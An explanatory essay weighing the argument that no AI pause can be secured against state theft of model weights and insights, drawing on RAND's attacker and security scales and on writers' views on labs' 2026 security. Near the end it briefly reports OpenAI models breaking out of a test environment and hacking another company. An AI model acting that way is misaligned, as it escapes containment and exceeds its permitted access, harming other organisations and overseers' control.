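# The skeptical case that no AI pause can be secured against theft

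## What a pause would have to protect, and from whom

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt to training or improving the most capable AI models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Its supporters mostly want time to learn how to keep such models under human control before developers build stronger ones. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to stop for six months.

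One objection to an AI pause is that a company that stops work still holds everything it has built. A state that wants the technology badly enough might break in, copy it and continue the work, in which case the pause would slow down only the people who agreed to it. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of pause, what there is to steal, who is trying to steal it and how far behind they are to begin with.

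### Halts and slowdowns

The smallest kind of pause is a halt by one company while its competitors continue. The company may stop only training its next model, while it still sells access to its existing ones, runs smaller experiments and pays researchers who keep having ideas. It could also stop all research, a far bigger step that is proposed much less often.

A national halt binds all developers in one country but not those abroad. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to start with something like this. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and signal seriousness to China, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government seemed set on racing regardless, Lifland would resume development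 as slowly as the United States could without losing. Businesses could keep using models already on sale during the pause, unless the government forbade that too.

In a verified international halt, several governments hold their developers back and agree to some means of checking on each other. Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter than that. Existing models could stay in service here too, but work on better ones would stop in every country that has signed.

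Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, popularized the term "pacing" for slowing the rate of AI improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. One way to do this is a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days at first (quoted in Lifland). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it can still train and sell models. Lifland's group estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

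For a security team, whether a company still serves customers matters about as much as whether it still trains models. RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organisation, pointed out in its study of model theft that commercial models have to be available online around the clock, which limits how far anyone can isolate them. A company that has stopped training but still answers millions of requests a day must keep its model's weights on machines that take traffic from the internet. If it also stopped serving customers, it could disconnect those machines, but it would lose its revenue.

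### What there is to take

That file contains the model's weights. A modern AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. The finished numbers are the weights, and they hold nearly everything the developer paid for. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and a few similar numbers), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). They take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per number, a common format, or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte, a heavily compressed one. RAND counts size as an advantage for the defender, since it is hard to move terabytes out of a building or a network unnoticed, but the file still fits on an external hard drive from an ordinary shop.

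Stealing a model means copying a file, so the original stays in place, the company's service runs as before, and nothing is missing to reveal the theft. The company permanently loses its exclusive hold on the model, because even if the thief returns a copy, nobody can be sure that the thief kept no others. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

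Using stolen weights is cheap compared with producing them. At 2024 prices, RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. Besides the weights, a thief needs enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thought that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief can then use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that its developer imposes on paying customers.

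Algorithmic insights are a second target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of weights, defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training run, run it faster or get better answers from it. Such know-how is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months.

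Insights are also much harder to secure than weights, which can be kept on a few guarded servers. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and some of the best are small. Experts the RAND team consulted said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, with no further research, and can reveal some of the techniques that went into them. A stolen insight supplies no model, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. This complicates a pause, because a company that halts its big training runs but keeps its researchers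 at work stops improving its weights but continues to accumulate insights that could be stolen.

The third thing worth taking is the model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other model's abilities. This requires no break-in, because the company sells the outputs. A halt in training would not stop distillation as long as existing models remain on sale.

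### RAND's two scales

The 2024 RAND study describes attackers more precisely than the phrase "a determined state" does. It sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each level includes the abilities of those below it.

| Step | People | Time | Budget, up to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries the same trick on thousands of companies |
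| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | A lone professional hacker looking for an easy way in |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | A well-known criminal gang, or a disgruntled senior researcher |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | $10 million | A routine operation by a leading state-sponsored group |
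| OC5 | 1,000, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | One of the few operations that a top cyber power puts first |

RAND groups the researcher with a criminal gang at OC3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The researcher has far less money and hacking skill than the gang but is already inside the organisation.

The important boundary for a pause is between OC4 and OC5 on RAND's scale. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a leading AI company should expect to be the target of some. OC5 covers only the handful of operations those states prioritize most, and each can have a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The scale rates operations, not countries, so the same intelligence service may send an OC4 team after one company and an OC5 team after another. Which one a paused AI company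 would face depends on how badly the state wants what the company has.

Defences have a matching scale, SL1 to SL5, with each level meant to stop attackers of the same number. An average technology company's protections amount to SL1, which is enough to stop hobbyists. SL2 is roughly good industry practice and should stop most lone professionals who are not trying especially hard. SL3 is meant to stop gangs and insiders. At this level, a company divides its network into segments, runs a programme to spot employees who may turn against it, and gives staff interfaces that let them use a model but make its weights hard to copy.

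SL4 is meant to defend against routine state operations and SL5 against top-priority ones. At these levels, the security measures change what it is like to work at the company. For protecting insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, staff vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company may need a government's help with some of this. It could also protect different assets at different levels, such as its weights at SL4 and its insights at SL2.

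RAND makes a weaker claim for its highest security level, SL5, than for the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attackers it is built for, or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. All of the levels rest on expert judgement (RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the 2024 study), and nobody has tested them by staging a billion-dollar attack.

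### The American lead

The lead is the number of months by which the most advanced developer is ahead of a rival. One way to measure it is to count the months between the leader's model first reaching a certain standard and a rival's model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group, compares countries on an index of general capability. From 2023 to about the start of 2026, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

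In July 2026 China's Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models overall, although it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Early government tests, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), put it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged it at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now", meaning that when progress speeds up, the same number of months covers a bigger difference in ability.

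Later estimates are similar. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). In the most recent estimate, from 30 November, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Six months is a reasonable working estimate, and a year is a generous one.

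The estimate that Chinese models are six months behind applies while both countries are racing to develop AI. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant figure is the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down. They split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. On that account, today's six-month gap already reflects whatever China has stolen so far. How the lead would change in a pause depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown, which the six-month figure doesn't show.

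In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model, partly to improve the security of its weights. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The first reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

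## The argument premise by premise, and who makes it

Amodei's objection does not depend on theft, since a rival could overtake a paused company by its own efforts. The argument from theft ends in much the same place but takes more steps to get there:

1. A state that makes it a priority will get into any private AI company.
2. Employees and suppliers give the state other ways in, whatever the company does.
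3. What the state steals lets it match the leading developer.
4. The state will not pause.
5. So a pause hands the lead to the thief.

Premises 1 and 2 are about security, and spies and network engineers are the people to ask about them. Premises 3 and 4 are about strategy, specifically what a rival could do with stolen weights or insights and what it would choose to do. An expert on how states break into networks may have no special insight into whether China would sign a treaty.

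### Why bad security is not enough

Suppose that Chinese intelligence has copied every file at a paused American company, so that premises 1 and 2 are completely true. If China has too few chips to make good use of the files, it still can't match the company. If China's government has agreed to a halt and keeps its word, the files go unused. The theft doesn't give China the lead in either case.

The conclusion can also be true when the security premises are false. Take a perfectly guarded company with a six-month lead. A rival that keeps working at its usual speed would draw level about six months into the halt, so theft could bring that date forward by six months at most. That makes a big difference to a four-month pause and a small one to a pause of five years. (Theft would matter more if much of the rival's usual speed came from American models.)

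Even if all four premises hold, a thief who copies the best model only draws level with its owner. To get ahead, the thief has to improve the model with its own chips and researchers before the owner resumes work. The newsletter post *America First*, from August 2026, raises this problem for copying through distillation. If Chinese companies depend on American models for their progress, they might not be able to take the lead once those models stopped improving. An American slowdown might then slow both countries, even without a treaty. The post calls this speculation. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, because a company that has stopped training has no newer ones to steal.

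The argument also requires that theft do more damage during a pause than it would otherwise. A company that races ahead can be robbed too, and the thieves would get better models. The essayist Gwern uses this point against people who want to race. If the United States builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) a year or two before China, other countries will know that it can be done, and they can "borrow/steal/imitate the first AGI". Gwern asks what good it does to win such a race and then stand by while the losers catch up.

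### Three versions of the security claim

When people agree that nobody can secure an AI company, some may mean that nobody can prevent theft at all, others that a private company can't, and others that prevention isn't worth the drawbacks. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomer" for people who hold the first or third view. They believe that AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated state attackers, or at least that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage calls this a reasonable view but rejects it, mainly because he thinks model weights, unlike most other secrets, are practical to guard.

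The absolute version turns up in informal discussion among security people. In one online exchange, a participant proposed that weights should be protected well enough that even one of China's top three hacking operations of the year would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years. A veteran of formal security work replied that fully state-proof security does not exist, and that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to keep a file that is in use safe from such an operation for two years. The veteran considered RAND's recommended measures inadequate because they don't cover several standard spying techniques, and thought companies wouldn't adopt even those measures. In the veteran's account, clients who ask for very high assurance tend to refuse the one thing that would provide it, then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

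The veteran's claim rests on experience, without cases or figures, and concerns a file in use for two years. A company that pauses for six months and takes its weights offline can protect them more easily. The veteran also said that one thing would work, which is not creating the target. A halt in training does that for the next model, although existing models remain exposed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a well-known advocate of the claim that private companies can't secure model weights against theft. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still be able to steal an AGI's weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought reducing the risk below 10% would take something like a government project. Governments can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers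 with prison and call on agencies that know how states attack. But governments get hacked too, and Aschenbrenner's own list of foreign hacks includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

If this version is right, it matters a great deal who orders the pause, because a company that stops voluntarily would still have only a private company's defences. A government that imposed a national halt could add its own protection, provided it was willing to pay for it and the companies were willing to accept it.

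Brundage makes the most detailed case that strong security would slow AI companies down too much. Equipment and guards are a smaller burden than the lost speed. Restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and dividing research into sealed compartments leaves fewer people looking at each problem. Staff already complain about using a company phone or two-factor authentication, and researchers who get annoyed enough can join a competitor. Brundage considers a measure that halves the speed of research untenable for a company whose closest competitor is a few months behind. Some traditional measures would do even more damage. Requiring a security clearance for everyone, for example, would exclude many of the foreign citizens on whom American AI companies rely, and so might destroy the advantage it was meant to protect.

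Companies also have weak incentives to pay these costs. Brundage points out that the public may never learn about a theft, in which case national security suffers but the company loses neither money nor reputation.

Aschenbrenner replies that this confuses a company's interest with its country's. A 10 percent slowdown may hurt one company against its competitors. But if every American company accepts it, the country still makes algorithmic progress at 90 percent of its full pace and keeps that progress as an edge over China. He thinks this is clearly better than going at full speed and having every result stolen instantly.

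The objection that security slows research is also much weaker during a pause, because a company that has paused has already decided to go slower. Measures that would be ruinous in the middle of a race, such as sealing off the weights for months while engineers rebuild the systems around them, are less disruptive when there is no training run to delay. They would still slow whatever work the company kept doing.

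### The same fear, different policies

None of these writers makes the whole argument from premise 1 to the conclusion that a pause hands over the lead. Aschenbrenner comes closest. He expects the Chinese state to make an all-out effort to steal from American AI companies, with thousands of people and billions of dollars, once it grasps what they are building. At the time of writing, he thought China's leaders had not fully grasped it, which gave the companies a chance to improve their defences as the threat grew. He also considers employees an easy route for theft, since a Chinese company could make a huge offer to anyone who knows the key ideas.

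Aschenbrenner considers some thefts much more valuable than others, a distinction the numbered argument leaves out. He thinks that stealing GPT-4 in 2024 without the recipe behind it would not have helped China much, but that stealing algorithmic insights would be worth as much to China as having ten times the computing power or more. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models set off an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Even from far behind, China could use the stolen model at once, and the American lead would vanish. He adds that China's government might then race ahead without safety precautions, which is a strong form of premise 4.

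Aschenbrenner concludes from this that the United States should lock down its AI companies and keep racing. He thinks the necessary security is achievable with the government's help, so he rejects the fatalism that the skeptical argument depends on. He also wants the lead partly so that the United States can slow down later, and on this view good security makes a later pause feasible. A lead of one or two years, unlike a lead of one or two months, would let the country spend an extra six months making its systems safe in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

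The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, gives the starkest version of the security premises. He assumes, without offering evidence, that China has fully penetrated every American AI company and gets "nightly downloads" of their research and code, and he suggests that bribing the cleaners to plug devices into laptops would be enough. If this were true, it would count against premise 3, because China would have been copying everything for more than two years and its best models would still be about six months behind.

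Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking, and in the meantime it hopes that smuggled chips and stolen technology will keep its models one to two years behind America's instead of four to five. Premise 3 requires theft to bring China level with America, but on this account theft only saves China several years.

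Other writers see bad security as a reason to slow down. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, accepts that a state could easily steal the companies' secrets, and that a stolen automated researcher would erase America's advantage. Harjas concludes that the United States should not let its companies push the frontier until they can withstand such attacks. Like Aschenbrenner, Harjas would use the lead for safety, but wants the security in place before companies build more powerful models.

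In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if other states can take most of it overnight. Slowing down would give the companies time to fix that. Parrack also believes the more important American advantage is computing power, which a thief can't copy. Whether that advantage would survive a pause is a separate question from theft, and it bears on premise 3.

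Harjas and Parrack both accept most of what the skeptic believes about security, but they draw nearly the opposite lesson because they assume that the company could use a pause to become much harder to steal from. A skeptic who uses theft as an argument against a pause has to assume that the company will be no harder to steal from at the end of the pause than at the start.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), by Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favours building the means to restrain AI development. One of his main worries is that badly designed restraint would cede ground to authoritarian regimes. Countries running a joint safety regime might also have to share algorithms and other secrets with one another, which would be politically difficult. Carlsmith notes that security may turn out to be so poor that this hardly matters,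 since a country has less reason to withhold secrets its rivals have already stolen.

### Opposing a pause without mentioning theft

The most prominent objections to a pause that cite China don't rely on premises 1 to 3. In November 2026 Amodei followed his point about authoritarian states with two more reasons not to stop: AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. All three reasons would stand even if every AI company had perfect security.

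Amodei opposed earlier calls for a pause for a different reason. He wrote in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught little about controlling more powerful ones. He thinks today's models are very informative, and that an extra year or two of study before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

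When critics object that even his milder plan would help China, Amodei responds mostly by discussing hardware. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked his essay. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, agrees with Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Restricting chips challenges premise 3 but not premises 1 or 2, since it aims to keep a rival from making full use of any model, stolen or not.

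Some critics think that even pacing concedes too much. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, written for the British website UnHerd, Leavy (2026) describes two ways a country can win the AI race. It can produce the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, one whose weights anyone may download and modify, or it can be first to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections and release tests require an owner who stays in charge of a model, and an open-weight model has no such owner once people have downloaded it. Leavy says China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Neither way of winning involves theft, and open-weight developers give away the same file that skeptics fear will be stolen.

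*The Perils of Pausing AI*, from the conservative American news site Free Beacon, uses hacking in a different argument against a pause. The article responds to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause. It argues that governments are under constant cyberattack and need the best AI to find and fix their weaknesses, so a pause would amount to unilateral disarmament. It is also skeptical of treaties. Five recognized states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American security guarantees, more than the treaty, with keeping that number low.

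In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) thinks that stopping AI progress and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder, but that choosing how fast to go could be sensible. The position might be worse because of theft, but it might also be worse because competitors had kept working. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* uses game theory to argue that a pause would hold only if the contest continued indefinitely, so that each side had future cooperation to lose by cheating, and if each side could check on the other. It claims that neither condition holds. The essay defends premise 4 by arguing against the hope that rivals would pause together.

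Premise 4 is thus the only premise that nearly all opponents of a pause share, and there is recent evidence for it. On 2 December 2026, at a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese AI advisers rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount." Gao wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. He advises the government but does not speak for it, and he was responding to American companies' calls for restraint, not to a treaty offer from Washington.

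Supporters of a pause often reply that they never proposed that the United States stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes this exchange. The supporter keeps describing a jointly monitored halt by both countries, and the opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead if the United States paused alone. To argue against a mutual pause, the skeptic has to defend a stronger form of premise 4, that China would refuse any deal or cheat on it.

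The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks China would refuse some deals and might accept others. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that China will not agree to a pacing arrangement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. If he is right, China's behaviour depends partly on what the United States offers and threatens, so a negotiation could make premise 4 false even if it is true today.

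## Can a determined state break into any private AI company?

The skeptic's first premise concerns a state that makes one company one of its top targets. RAND's 2024 study is the most systematic estimate of what such a state could do. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government specialists in information security, eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and two experts on insider threats. The researchers used the interviews and published literature to identify 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, which they call attack vectors and sort into nine categories. These range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to picking up stray electronic signals and seizing the building with soldiers. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods.

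The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each of the five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation could carry out the attack. It reflects whether the victim is likely to have the weakness and whether the attacker could exploit it and would accept the cost and risk. The researchers circulated draft scores, invited corrections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. The final scores are a rough midpoint of the experts' opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

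Eight of the 38 attack vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3, the level of criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but higher for state operations. A company that is well secured against criminals may therefore have no defence against a state that uses any of these eight.

### An ordinary company as the victim

RAND asked its experts to score these attacks against a victim with SL1 defences, which is what an average technology company has. If an attack was aimed at a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the victim had that defence too. A high score for OC5 attackers therefore means that they could probably carry out the attack against an ordinary company. The experts did not score attacks on a company at SL4, so the scores should not be read as the chance that a state could rob a well-defended AI lab.

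RAND also counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when the attacker would need several more attacks to reach them. A state that can carry out any one of these attacks may still fail if a company's defenses require it to succeed at enough of them in sequence. RAND's higher security levels rely on this, calling for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. As an illustration, an attacker with a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer would have a 25 percent chance of getting through all of them at SL3, about 6 percent at SL4 and about 0.4 percent at SL5.

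That arithmetic overstates the defender's security, because real layers are rarely independent. One stolen administrator account, or one flaw in software that several layers share, can open more than one layer at once. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If an operation has a 10 percent chance of success, five tries give about a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts matter more for routine OC4 operations, which the leading states run by the hundred, than for the handful of OC5 operations.

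RAND suspected that its scores were too low. It assumed that states have methods no outside expert knows about. States also reuse their tools, so a break-in costs them far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. They also operate on a large scale. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. The scores also date from 2024, before AI models became good at hacking.

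### The split among the experts

RAND's interviewees mostly agreed about how to stop amateurs and lone professionals, but they disagreed almost completely about the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

I find no way to average those two opinions, since one makes premise 1 false and the other makes it true for good.

 

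The experts disagreed most about spies, physical break-ins, suppliers and stray signals, where there is the least public evidence, and differed little about ordinary hacking. They also disagreed about remedies: some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice. A skeptic can fairly quote both statements, but neither means that such security will never be possible. RAND deliberately excluded from SL5 any measure that would need novel research. The work remaining in 2024 was mostly engineering, such as building hardware that lets a model answer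 questions without exposing its weights. Under SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world except when the model is serving users.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, gave a talk in February 2024 titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). He argued that securing the weights needs no new fundamental science, only a great deal of work and money, and guessed that SL5 would cost an AI company about a third of its budget. He expected commercial incentives to lead companies to reach SL3, and perhaps some of them to reach SL4, but no further.

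### What states have broken into

Much of the support for Premise 1 is historical. Ladish's first example is the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone. Chinese hackers stole many of the plans and designs, and China built a similar-looking aircraft. The hackers broke into some of the less secure of the project's many contractors and used that access to reach others. The break-ins reported in 2009 had begun about two years earlier.

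Hackers stole millions of security-clearance files, along with fingerprints, from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on US government staff. They had been in the network for almost a year when the agency noticed them in April 2015. The theft also exposed CIA officers, even though the CIA kept its own records elsewhere. The CIA often posts its officers abroad as diplomats, so China could look for American diplomats who should have had a clearance file but didn't. The United States had to bring a number of officers home.

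The United States and Israel used malicious software called Stuxnet to sabotage the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which, as Brundage notes, Iran had gone to great lengths to protect. The operation took several years and reportedly cost around a billion dollars, which is the budget RAND gives for OC5. It is the best evidence that a top state can reach machines that their owner has cut off from the internet. But the attackers only had to get a small program in, so the operation is not evidence that anyone could get terabytes of model weights out.

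Hackers have also breached private companies with good security. In 2009 Chinese hackers stole trade secrets from Google and other leading American firms in a campaign called Operation Aurora, which began with phishing messages to selected employees. RAND also cites an operation that put spyware on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a computer security company.

This record shows that importance alone doesn't protect a secret, but many of the victims had poor security. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that most major past intrusions came from poor basic security, such as default passwords, unencrypted data and logins that needed only a password. Those intrusions don't show that a state could break into a well-secured company. The public also hears about some successful break-ins but almost never about failed ones, so nobody can work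 out a success rate from the record.

In Ladish's summary, advanced states can compromise almost any target, but doing so is expensive enough that they must choose which ones to attack. Their most valuable tools exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Finding a good one can cost millions of dollars, and each use risks exposing the flaw, which the maker then repairs. These limits offer a leading AI company little protection, because it would be valuable enough to justify the expense.

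### Secrets that have stayed safe

Brundage contrasts these cases with two kinds of secret that have mostly stayed safe. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, although plenty of people would have liked to. He argues that guarding a bomb is harder than leaving it in a bunker, because nuclear planners have to keep weapons ready for use at any moment. He says governments have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years on keeping weapons both ready and secure.

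His other example is closer to computing. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a chain of digital signatures that ends in a few private keys held by organisations called root certificate authorities. Someone who stole one of these keys could impersonate websites on a huge scale. The keys would be worth billions to a thief and billions of people depend on them, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

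The nuclear comparison is the weaker of the two, because a bomb is an object that a thief has to carry away, and its owner will notice, whereas model weights are information. Weights are more like the bomb's design, which the United States failed to keep secret. Soviet spies had a description of the first American plutonium bomb in 1945. This does not refute Brundage's claim that major investment in security can pay off.

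Root keys are information, so they make a fairer test. But they are also tiny, and software rarely needs them. Their owners can lock them inside devices that sign messages without revealing the key. A model's weights, by contrast, must be stored on many chips and used for every answer the model gives, while engineers keep changing the systems around them.

Brundage answers that a model's weights can be in constant use without being readable. Almost everyone who uses a model, including the researchers at the company that made it, needs only its answers, not its weights. A company could in principle build a data centre whose cables carry only certain kinds of questions and answers, up to a daily limit, with anything else triggering an alarm. The weights would then be hard to steal because the file is so large, whereas a root key is short enough to read out over the telephone. Brundage says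 that break-ins usually exploit faulty software or deceive people, and that the right design could make weights more like the contents of a deep vault. He concedes that this is "not by any means trivial" but has yet to see an argument that it is impossible.

This seems right about what a company could build, but it doesn't describe what companies had built when Brundage wrote. He expected that the measures they could afford on their own would not stop sophisticated states. For now, a weights file in commercial use is as valuable as a root key, but its exposure is closer to that of an ordinary company server. Taking the file out of service would bring its protection much closer to that of a root key kept in a vault.

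A recent warning also complicates the example of the root keys. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). An attacker who can break the mathematics behind a key doesn't need to steal it, however well the owner guards it. Weights don't have this weakness, since nobody can calculate them from public information, but the encryption that protects them in storage and in transit might.

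### How well the labs defend themselves in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of unreleased models, also puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3.

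Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since outsiders can easily miss both defences and weaknesses. But in an August risk report, which Faisal describes, Anthropic itself called its security insufficient for its more capable models. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states that combine new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer meets that standard. A company has an incentive to overstate its security, so this admission deserves more weight than the outside estimates.

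Anthropic has never promised to stop a determined state. The security standard in an earlier version of its safety policy covered criminal gangs, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but it covered state programmes only when they used broad, untargeted techniques. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that the promise to resist corporate spies must cover spies working for Google, Microsoft or Amazon, and that Anthropic probably fell short of it. In its current policy, Anthropic describes its plans for security and other areas as public goals that are "not hard commitments", and says it will openly grade its own progress.

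In early 2024 Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. If his guess and the latest assessments are both about right, the labs have moved up by less than one level in almost three years, while their models became far more valuable to steal. The labs are trying to catch up. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that they were recruiting from American spy agencies. Rosen wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, and accepts that this could slow their work. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the government should require them to do more.

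Some recent security lapses did not require a state attacker. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company. In the spring of 2026 a few contractors got hold of a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access for about two weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company. They could put questions to the model but did not take its weights.

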